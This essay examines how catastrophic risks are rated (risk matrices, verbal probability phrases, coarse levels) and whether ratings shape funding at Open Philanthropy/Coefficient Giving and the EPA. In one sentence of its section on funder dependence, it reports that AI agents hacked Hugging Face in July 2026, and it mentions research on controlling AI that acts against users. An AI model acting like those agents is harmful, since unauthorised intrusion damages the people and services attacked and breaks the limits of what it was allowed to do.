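Many organisations turn rating labels into numbers, then add, average or multiply them. The same labels can be given different numbers. Krisper lists several common schemes, including 1 to 5, 0 to 4, and a doubling series from 1 to 16. The choice of scheme can change which of two hypothetical threats ranks first.

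| Numbers for "very low" to "very high" | Very high likelihood, low harm | High likelihood, high harm | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Second threat |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 + 2 = 18 | 8 + 8 = 16 | First threat |

Averaging gives the same reversal, because each average is half the total.

Multiplying likelihood by harm is especially risky if the lowest label counts as zero, because many existential threats have a very low likelihood and very high harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, such a threat scores 1 × 5 = 5, more than the 2 × 2 = 4 of a threat that is low on both. On a scale from 0 to 4, the existential threat scores 0 × 4 = 0, less than the other threat's 1 × 1 = 1.

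The direction of the scale can change which threat ranks as worse. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers' (SPE) summary of a study of matrices in the oil industry, giving worse threats higher scores is one of two common practices, and the choice of direction can reverse rankings, a result SPE calls "arbitrary". For example, one threat might be high on both likelihood and harm, while another has very high likelihood and medium harm. If 5 is the worst score, multiplying likelihood by harm gives 16 for the first threat and 15 for the second, so the first ranks as worse. If 1 is the worst score, the products are 4 and 3, and the second ranks as worse because it has the lower number.

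Labels can also lose information needed to rank risks correctly, even before anyone does arithmetic with them. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* describes two imaginary bioterrorism agents, scored from 1 to 6 for accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. The first scores 3, 3 and 6, and the second scores 4 on everything. If the risk is the product of the three scores, the second agent is riskier, at 64 to the first's 54. But 3 and 4 both count as "medium", so the first agent is labelled medium, medium and high, while the second is labelled medium throughout, and the first looks worse.

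None of this rules out adding together scores that have a fixed meaning, such as those on 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scales, because renumbering those scales would change what the scores mean.

A rater can test a ranking based on ordinary labels by renumbering the labels in several ways that keep their order. If the rater renumbers each factor separately, one threat is sure to stay ranked at or above another only if it is at least as high on every factor. Any other ranking depends partly on the numbers the rater happened to choose.

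### How people read "likely" and "unlikely"

When raters avoid numbers, readers supply their own. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff described the prospects as "fair". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) records in a footnote that a general involved was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. He thought the misreading of "fair" was one of the key misunderstandings in the project.

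The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent such misunderstandings by giving each phrase an official range of probabilities. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how well this works. The researchers showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, and asked them to estimate the probability that the IPCC authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also look up the official ranges, and some saw a numerical range beside each phrase. The table compares the median answers of people who saw a range in the sentence with those of everyone else.

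| Phrase | Official meaning | Median without a range in the sentence | Median with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the phrases were given without a numerical range, the median reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without a range, 64% put the phrases in the wrong order at least once, compared with 50% when a range was given.

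The results for the low phrases may exaggerate the problem. Several of those sentences contained a double negative, such as one saying that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent, and some volunteers may have lost track of what was unlikely. But readers outside Illinois also misread the IPCC's language. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a later paper by Budescu, Por and colleagues, covered 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. According to Fordham Now, a Fordham University news site, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases.

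Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, found a similar effect with sentences from US intelligence reports. They asked 924 people for the lowest and highest probability each phrase could mean, then measured the overlap with the official range. If someone reads "very unlikely" as 1–15%, for example, that range shares 10 percentage points with the official 5–20%. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the overlap is 53%.

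| How people saw the official range | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% |
| In a table, one click away | 39% |
| In a box that appeared under the mouse pointer | 40% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% |

Of the people given a link to the table, 47% opened it, so a rater who defines "high" in an appendix can expect about half of readers not to look it up. Interpretations of "unlikely" and "very unlikely" also varied more than those of "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for existential risk ratings, which mostly concern small probabilities.

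*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites literature reviews which found that most people use verbal labels fairly consistently but differ a good deal from one another. One panel member's labels may therefore be in a sensible order even when colleagues use the same labels differently. Budescu and his co-authors call this an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone understands a phrase as they do.

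Official definitions of "likely" also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several, and Wintle's team gives the American one. The term means 66–100% to the IPCC, 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 60–90% to NATO and 55–80% to US intelligence agencies. A 58% chance is therefore "likely" for a US intelligence analyst but not for a climate scientist following the IPCC. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* finds that researchers are united in criticising the use of such terms without numbers.

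The scales also lack the terms to distinguish between very unlikely existential risks. The IPCC's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. Over a thirty-year period, it would apply to both a supereruption and the impact of a three-kilometre asteroid, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 600.

Before publishing a rating, a rater can ask a few intended readers to write down the probability they attach to each label. If their answers for neighbouring labels overlap heavily, the labels need numbers beside them.

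### The phrases on Open Philanthropy's sheet

Open Philanthropy's 2015 comparison of threats is a good candidate for this check. It describes how likely the worst scenario is for each of eleven threats. Eight descriptions begin with "highly uncertain" and end with some form of "plausible". The other three, for volcanoes, asteroids and atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom), are "very unlikely" or "extremely unlikely".

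The eight descriptions do little to show which threats are more likely. A powerful AI with the wrong values and the complete failure of antibiotics are both "highly uncertain but plausible", although staff rated the risk from AI high and the risk from antibiotic resistance low. The ratings presumably differ because of the harm each would do, but readers cannot tell whether staff also thought one more likely. An engineered pandemic is "quite plausible", which Americans usually read as more than plausible and many British readers as less, so they could disagree about whether the pandemic is more or less likely than the AI disaster.

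The sheet defines only two phrases with numbers, "very likely" as above 50% and "relatively likely" as above 20%. It uses both for milder scenarios, such as a natural pandemic or an eruption that cools the atmosphere and disrupts farming. The numbers are useful mainly because readers would not expect them. For example, a 25% chance would be "relatively likely" on the sheet but "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

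Staff had fair reasons to write this way, since they were choosing what to investigate, said openly that their assessments were informal, and used "highly uncertain" to warn readers about the quality of the evidence. A wide probability range would have given the same warning and allowed comparisons. If one colleague had written "0.1–5%" and another "5–30%", they would have discovered a disagreement that could have gone unnoticed if both had written "plausible".

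### The case for coarse levels

Turchin and Denkenberger know of Cox's criticism but still prefer broad levels, because they think an exact figure can mislead more than a broad level does. They call the 19% chance of human extinction this century, from the 2008 conference poll, meaningless over-precision. They add that published estimates of global risks often have no confidence interval, so readers cannot tell a careful measurement from a guess.

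Uncertainty can be very large even for asteroids. The two authors cite an estimate of how often impacts would kill at least 10,000 people in the contiguous United States. Its 90% range runs from once in 1,900 years to once in 520,000 years, a factor of about 270. A single number would hide that range, and so would a single colour, because most bands on the six-colour scale span only a factor of 100.

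Their other defence is that the right action often does not depend on the exact probability. Whether that is true depends on the cost of acting. Suppose a programme costs *C* and would remove a fraction *f* of the probability *p* of a disaster that would do damage *L*. By expected value, the programme is worthwhile if

*p* × *f* × *L* > *C*

or, equivalently, if *p* is above *C* / (*f* × *L*). Take a programme that removes a tenth of the risk. If it costs 0.001% of the possible damage, it is worthwhile for any probability above 0.01%. Every orange threat qualifies, and a more exact figure would change nothing. If it costs 0.1% of the damage, the threshold is 1%, in the middle of the orange band, and the colour does not settle the question.

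Coarse rating levels, such as colours, are better suited to deciding whether to take a cheap measure than to deciding which of two threats should get a limited budget, because they don't rank threats that share a level.

Rounding can also lose information. When Friedman and colleagues replaced the numerical probabilities in 888,328 forecasts about world politics with coarser ones that matched common verbal phrases, the forecasts consistently became less accurate, even with the categories recommended to intelligence analysts. This is evidence against assuming that the extra detail in an estimate is always noise. It does not show that anyone can distinguish a 2% chance of extinction from a 3% chance, because those forecasters answered questions whose outcomes they would learn.

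Some practitioners also defend matrices as good communication tools despite their flaws. They made this argument when the decision analyst Reidar Bratvold criticised matrices before an industry audience. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that he responded by asking why risk management should aim to be simple. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studied how to communicate risk, tested a redesigned grid with the public, in which cells get larger as the risk increases. Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* says that the design helped, and that the UK's 2020 National Risk Register used it. Even so, people got only 11 of 18 questions right.

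A paper summarised in JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve risk-management decisions. That does not prove that matrices make decisions worse, since people without one may rely on whichever threat was last in the news. But the best argument for matrices supports using bands as a summary, and a rater can publish the estimates behind the summary as well.

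### Putting a rating through the checks

A rater can combine the checks into one procedure:

1. **Publish the definitions.** State the event, the time horizon and the range for each level, and repeat the range beside the label wherever it appears.
2. **Ask a second panel to rate blind.** Its members should receive the same definitions and evidence, but not the first panel's ratings. Allow for agreement by luck. If each panel independently rates eight of ten threats "high" and two "low", they will agree on 6.8 threats on average by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so agreement on eight is not impressive.
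3. **Move the cut-offs.** Shift each one up and down, and note which threats change level.
4. **Replace the levels with ranges.** The ranges need not be equally wide. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors narrow the standard range for "likely" to 65–75%, for example, where the data justify it. In the Illinois experiment, people who saw narrower ranges gave narrower interpretations, so readers do notice.
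5. **Keep only the ranks that survive.** Report the other threats as tied, or explain which assumption decides between them.

The 2022 forecasting tournament provides a rough test of the rating. Its superforecasters and experts can stand in for the two panels, although they debated with one another and so did not rate blind. The table shows which colours their median estimates of extinction risk by 2100 would receive as the border between yellow and orange moves, treating the period as roughly a century.

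| Border | AI, superforecasters (0.38%) | Nuclear weapons, superforecasters (0.074%) | AI, experts (3%) | Nuclear weapons, experts (0.55%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Orange | Orange | Orange | Orange |
| 0.1% (published) | Orange | Yellow | Orange | Orange |
| 0.5% | Yellow | Yellow | Orange | Orange |
| 1% | Yellow | Yellow | Orange | Yellow |

The colours are sensitive to where the border between them is set. With the published border, superforecasters would give AI a higher colour than nuclear weapons, but experts would not. With the border at 1%, only the experts would give AI the higher colour.

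The ranking of the threats is more reliable than their colours. Each panel put the risk from AI about five times as high as the risk from nuclear weapons. The ranges from the lower to the higher estimate overlap slightly, at 0.38–3% for AI and 0.074–0.55% for nuclear weapons, but only because the experts gave higher figures for both threats. A rater should therefore compare the threats within each panel before comparing the ranges.

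Superforecasters and experts disagree on the order for catastrophe, with superforecasters putting nuclear weapons first and experts putting AI first. A careful rater could therefore publish the two as tied for catastrophe, while still placing AI above nuclear weapons for extinction. A better test would have one mixed panel rate both threats, because each of the experts' figures comes from a different group of specialists.

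## Following the rating to research money

A ranking that puts AI above nuclear weapons has no effect until somebody moves money or staff because of it. Whether that happens is hard to establish, because funders publish their priorities and their grants but seldom what they would have paid for otherwise. High ratings and large grants can go together for at least three reasons:

- A funder spends according to its own rating. In that case, the rating should come before the grants, and the grants should change when the rating does.
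- A rating persuades someone else, such as another donor or a legislature. Evidence for this would be money from people who had no part in the rating.
- A funder has already made its choice and uses the rating to explain it. Such a rating will tend to stay the same when the facts behind it change.

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, has published enough about its priorities for outsiders to compare them with its grants. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a useful contrast because its experts ranked risks but had little power to redirect funding.

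### How AI became Open Philanthropy's first priority

In 2014, Open Philanthropy's staff hoped to choose a few fields for commitments lasting several years, with each field getting much of at least one employee's time and $5–30 million a year. By early 2015, they had replaced this plan with a longer list of priorities and were looking for an outstanding grant or recruit in any field near the top. The ranking, which put biosecurity first and AI in the next group, therefore guided their search but did not set any field's share of the budget.

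Other donors' grants also influenced the rating. Elon Musk's $10 million pledge in early 2015 left staff unsure how crowded the AI field was. They planned to keep in close touch with the Future of Life Institute, which would distribute the money, to see which gaps remained. They also helped pay for the institute's first call for proposals.

By the following year, Musk had turned his attention and a good deal of money to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he knew of no other private funder of that size concerned with the risks, and he called the field highly neglected. Its neglectedness had been rated unclear little more than a year earlier, and the rating changed partly because Musk had changed his plans.

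The judgement also depended on which money the rater counted. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the commitments to OpenAI at $1 billion. A rater who counted all of it as safety spending would have found 100 times what Musk had pledged, a difference of four points on 80,000 Hours' scale. Karnofsky saw a large and growing field of AI research, but thought little of the work was meant to reduce the risks.

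His main doubt had long been whether anyone could do useful work so early. Conversations about unsolved technical problems reduced that doubt, as did his forecast of at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. He meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

The forecast made AI more important in Karnofsky's rating, because a field that might need decades to grow had to start early. It also made AI more tractable, because research on the methods of 2016 was more likely to be relevant to systems built within 20 years than to systems built a century later. He wrote that if he had thought the 20-year chance negligible, AI would still have been one of the organisation's fields, but with a lower priority.

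The forecast itself was harder to check. One survey of leading AI researchers implied a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 based on the median answer, or by 2034 based on the mean. But Karnofsky suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three researchers who were close friends of his, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He acknowledged that they were not a representative sample, and that he could not document most of the conversations behind his view.

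Karnofsky also acknowledged that he might be working in an "echo chamber". To test his views, the organisation asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside its circle, and 25 had done so by the time he wrote. He met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. However, a few prominent researchers he thought likely to be sceptical had declined, and most of those who took part had not spent much time on the subject. Their general approval is therefore weak support for a high rating.

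Open Philanthropy seems to have acted on its own rating, since AI rose in its ranking before the large grants began. But in 2014 Karnofsky already thought AI more promising than his colleague Alexander Berger did, so the 2016 rating may partly have reflected that earlier preference. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that Open Philanthropy had deliberately designed its process to give major weight to the views of individual leaders. His opinion may therefore have produced both the rating and the grants.

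### The grants since then

For 2016, Karnofsky planned a bigger bet on AI than on any other field. Because few projects were ready for funding, the bet was mostly senior employees' time, which was scarcer than money. A news article, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, credits the Future of Life Institute with helping to persuade him. According to an extract that the Lifeboat Foundation posted in October 2016, Open Philanthropy had by then given about $7.5 million for work on AI risk, including $5.5 million for a new centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

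Ten years later, the sums are far larger. The figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by its president, Emily Oehlsen.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | On course for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by about September |
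| AI as a multiple of biosecurity | 5.6 | 5.4 | |

AI moved ahead of biosecurity in staff time in 2016, and in money by 2024 at the latest. Biosecurity received $30 million in 2024, which was at the top of the range that staff had imagined ten years earlier for a major commitment. AI received more than five times as much.

Totals by field are approximate. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists a $2.32 million grant to Global Shield under AI, although the grant is for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general. The same grant also appears in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity list, so adding the two lists together would count it twice.

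The lists also suggest that AI was ahead in early 2025 because it received more grants, not bigger ones. A run of 25 biosecurity grants, with titles going back to 2023, totals about $34 million. A run of 25 AI grants, one with no amount shown, totals about $28 million, and every title with a date is from 2025. Grant sizes changed too in 2026, when the funder made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million. The largest for AI safety, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It was roughly equal to all the biosecurity grants Oehlsen reported for the year so far.

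Funding for both AI and biosecurity slightly more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, which does not fit a simple account in which AI's rising priority drew money away from biosecurity. Both grew faster than the funder's total giving. Berger (2026) reports in an excerpt from *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. If the total was exactly $1 billion and the increase exactly 50%, AI's share rose from about 25% to 35%, and biosecurity's from 4.5% to 6.5%.

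Oehlsen's first reason for speeding up is that transformative AI is expected sooner than before. She had moved her own forecast earlier because of progress in AI's abilities, the spread of AI agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies and her own daily use of the technology. But she thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if such AI were a long way off. Karnofsky in 2016 would also have funded AI work regardless of the date, so for both of them the date mainly determines how urgently to fund it.

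Her other main reason, unrelated to danger, is that she expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well when it arrives. Hiring takes time, so she values a dollar today above a dollar in two years.

A bigger overall budget also explains part of the growth. Coefficient Giving is giving more to global health and farm animal welfare too, and its support for the charity evaluator GiveWell includes the pledge announced in GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving says its largest grant ever, $276 million given jointly with GiveWell, will pay for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It could therefore be giving more to AI work without having changed its view of how AI compares with malaria.

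### Whether a funder's ratings persuade other donors

Coefficient Giving's founding donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune comes from Facebook. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, that over $200 million of the money the organisation directed in 2025 came from other donors. That is about a fifth of the total, so outsiders also follow its advice.

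Outside donors have mostly followed the organisation on other subjects. When it changed its name, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that they had given more than $300 million over about two years, mainly to global health causes it had recommended. Its judgements about catastrophic risk may also have persuaded some donors, but these donations are weak evidence of that. Donors may find health recommendations easier to accept because charities can count the bed nets they hand out and the deaths they prevent.

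The open letter on AI came before Musk's pledge and also changed the minds of Open Philanthropy's staff, who then gave to the same institute. The letter may have persuaded both donors to give, or its organisers may already have been talking to both. A list of grants does not show which explanation is right.

### The EPA's ranking of 1987

In 1986 the head of the EPA asked some 75 of its managers and experts to compare the problems the agency might work on. Over nine months they ranked 31 problems, from abandoned waste sites to global warming, with separate rankings for cancer, other harm to health, damage to nature, and "welfare" effects such as damage to buildings. They called their report *Unfinished Business*.

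Morgenstern, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency's policy analysis, wrote in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' estimates of risk. Indoor radon and global warming, for example, ranked high on some kinds of risk but received little effort, while hazardous waste sites ranked medium or low but received a great deal. A panel of outside scientists reached much the same conclusion in 1990, according to *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

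The table shows the ranking beside the agency's budget from eight years later. The budget figures come from Teich's *The Federal Budget and Environmental Priorities*.

| Problem | Experts' ranking, 1987 | Public concern | Share of EPA budget, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste, including the Superfund clean-up programme | Medium or low | High | 28% |
| Common air pollutants | High on three kinds of risk, or at least medium on all four | High | Just under 10% for all air programmes |
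| Pesticides | As for air pollutants | Medium | 1.6% |
| Global warming | High for nature and welfare, low for health | Low | 0.4% (research only) |

The ranking clearly had not radically changed the budget. But the 1995 shares don't show that it had no effect, because hazardous waste might have received an even larger share without the ranking. Spending is also a poor measure of priority. Teich points out that a satellite may cost a hundred times as much as a field study without being a hundred times as important, and that other parts of government may already cover a problem. The EPA spent $23 million on research into global change in 1995, while NASA's Earth Observing System, which studies the planet from space, received $591 million.

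Spending can also be right even when it doesn't match the risk ranking. The experts ranked the risks remaining under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was spending heavily to contain it. Morgenstern thought this was true of water pollution from factories and cities, where cutting the budget might bring the danger back. He did not think it explained the low ranking of hazardous waste, because those risks looked low even without a long history of spending.

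The experts had left out cost and feasibility. This kept the project manageable and made it less threatening to the participants, whose own programmes were being compared, but it meant that the ranking alone could not be used to set a budget. Morgenstern still suspected that money would do more good in the high-risk, low-effort fields, because first steps such as basic research and public information tend to be cheap and effective. He was arguing from neglectedness long before 80,000 Hours existed, though he admitted that he had not done the analysis to support his view.

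Even with a complete analysis, the law would have limited how far the EPA could act on it. The agency's budget had three main parts: its own operations, grants for water systems, and trust funds for work such as cleaning up toxic waste. *Reinventing Environmental Regulation Via the Government Performance and Results Act* (Steinzor and Piermattei, 1998) explains that the agency could not move money between them. Within a single appropriation, it could shift up to $1 million between programmes without formal approval from Congress, according to GAO. About a dozen separate laws set out what the agency had to do, often with deadlines, and Congress did not accept work on a more serious danger as an excuse for missing one.

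Research budgets were also constrained. Shifrin's *Not by Risk Alone* describes how Congress built them up from sections of different laws and individual budget lines, so nobody compared all the competing projects at once. Officials routinely called research on preventing pollution a top priority, yet the 1991 request for it was $11.3 million, less than the cost of cleaning up one failed recycling plant.

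The ranking changed how the agency prepared its budget requests. For the 1991 budget, staff assessed each proposed change by how much risk reduction it would gain or lose. Spending on research that cut across air, water and land doubled from $164 million in 1993 to $329 million in 1995. Teich links this to an effort to look beyond the topics required by individual laws. The scientists had recommended this broader research in 1990, though their advice was only one of several influences.

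Around 2000 the EPA told the Senate that comparisons of risk were one of many things it considered, and that it would probably never set its budget mechanically from them. It argued that it had a duty to obey the laws of an elected Congress and to respond to communities' worries, even about problems that ranked low. Whether that is a failure to set priorities depends partly on one's view of democracy. Private foundations have no such duty, so they can act on their ratings more easily, but it is also harder for anyone else to correct their mistakes.

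During the 1990s the agency also spent about $1 million a year helping states, cities and Native American tribes rank their own problems. It told senators that some of these rankings had led to funding for projects that the governments were already considering. The rankings may have persuaded officials to fund these projects, or officials may have used them to defend what they wanted to do anyway.

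### What happens to threats with low ratings

A low rating had different consequences at the two organisations. The EPA's hazardous waste programmes kept their funding because Congress had written them into law. Even within Superfund, spending did not fully follow risk. GAO's *Superfund* (1995) found that the EPA had not fully carried out its policy of cleaning up the worst sites first. Regional offices had so many sites waiting for assessment that they used other factors to choose among them.

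At Open Philanthropy, a low rating mainly meant that staff would stop looking for projects to fund. They could still make small grants after a light investigation, so a good proposal on volcanoes might have succeeded if someone had brought it to them. Ending the search does little damage when other funders are active, as they were on climate change. It matters more for threats that few people study, such as supervolcanoes. However, governments are the obvious bodies to pay for monitoring supervolcanoes, and one foundation's choice can hardly be the main reason they do too little.

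A funder may also return to a low-priority threat as a different kind of problem. Antibiotic resistance had the lowest priority in 2015, but in 2026 Coefficient Giving published a new investigation of resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, in which it estimated the burden of disease and looked for work to fund. The two judgements are consistent because a problem can be a minor threat to civilisation and still be a major cause of death. But someone who saw only the 2015 rating could easily have concluded that the funder had no reason to look at antibiotic resistance again.

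Small programmes run a further risk when money is short. Shifrin notes that Congress sometimes ended budget negotiations by cutting every programme by the same proportion. A 10% cut that a large programme survives may leave a small one with too little money to produce useful results, so that the remaining 90% is wasted.

### Depending on one donor

Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might act against their users, is an example of what a dominant funder can make possible. Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and still finances it, and its staff recently recommended more than $70 million for the group over two years. In July 2026 AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Redwood was one of the two main outside groups OpenAI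 called in.

Few other donors could replace that funding. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports five grants, worth about $1.2 million in total, from the charity's catastrophic risks fund and its supporters. Over half a year, Redwood's share of the Coefficient Giving money would be about $17.5 million, or 15 times as much. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 from Founders Pledge and a grant of $5.1 million from Open Philanthropy.

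An organisation in this position has good reason to avoid offending its main donor, even if the donor never asks for anything. Cremer describes scholars who feared offending funders, a pressure that grantmakers cannot remove just by saying they welcome criticism. A centre is also vulnerable to its university, which can close it, as happened to the Future of Humanity Institute.

A funder that pays for the evidence behind its own ratings may influence that evidence. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, whose data many people use to judge how fast AI is advancing. If the funder's priorities depend partly on expected dates, it has an interest in what Epoch finds. Epoch has nevertheless published results that do not particularly support the funder's outlook, such as its check of forecasts for 2025. One such result does not rule out subtler effects,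 such as influence over which questions a group studies.

Critics also object that a funder of this size explains too little. *Should Open Philanthropy build detailed quantitative models which estimate global catastrophic risk*, a question on a discussion forum, put the organisation's spending on catastrophic risks at $828 million (in 2022 dollars) by February 2024. The questioner complained that Open Philanthropy had published no detailed model of their likelihood. Someone replied that it had published a long report on the danger from power-seeking AI. The questioner answered that the report's author had guessed the probabilities directly and multiplied them, and had mainly wanted to set out the arguments.

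The funder may have unpublished models, and it has good reason to keep some details about pathogens private. But the questioner pointed out that an analyst can estimate the risk of a biological attack from general historical rates without describing any pathogen. The case for publishing is stronger now, because Coefficient Giving expects to commit more to AI in one year than it had spent on all catastrophic risks by then.

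The organisation's leaders want to reduce the concentration of funding mainly by finding more donors, and Tuna says she always wanted its research to be useful to people other than herself and her husband. More donors would protect research groups if the couple changed their minds, but would do less to protect the field from a mistaken rating if they all took advice from the same staff.

Faster decisions have the same drawback. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety won $10 million twelve days after the first conversation. Speed is valuable if transformative AI is a few years away, but it leaves less time to question the rating behind the grant.

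The organisation has at least tolerated disagreement at the top. Berger, who now runs the funder, ranked AI third in 2014 and was somewhat sceptical of the focus on it. The funder is about to commit more than $1 billion to AI in a year.

### What a causal claim would need

To show that a rating affected funding, a researcher would first need dated records of the rating and of each funding decision, including rejections. Published grants leave out the rejected applications, where a rating may have its largest effect. For the EPA, the records would have to separate what the agency requested from what Congress approved, because the ranking could have changed only the request.

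The researcher would then need a comparison. One option is to compare threats just above and just below a funder's cut-off, which should be similar apart from the rating. Open Philanthropy's 2015 list has only about a dozen threats, too few for this. The EPA's work with the states offered a better comparison, since some states ranked their problems and others did not. But the states volunteered, and those that wanted to change their budgets were probably more willing to take part. If the agency had chosen at random which applicants to help first, researchers could have compared their later spending with that of the states still waiting.

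News that changes a rating may also change donors' minds directly. When forecasters start to expect advanced AI sooner, a funder may raise its rating of AI risk, but its donors read the same forecasts and may want to give more regardless of the rating. Rating changes unrelated to news, such as those that correct a calculation error, would be the best evidence of whether ratings themselves affect funding.

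Finally, the researcher would have to track funding from all donors. Suppose a high rating leads one donor to add $10 million to a field, and a second donor, who now thinks the field less neglected, to withdraw $6 million. The first donor's accounts would show a $10 million increase, but the field would have gained only $4 million. Musk's 2015 pledge could have discouraged Open Philanthropy from funding AI work in the same way, but Open Philanthropy contributed to that round of grants instead.
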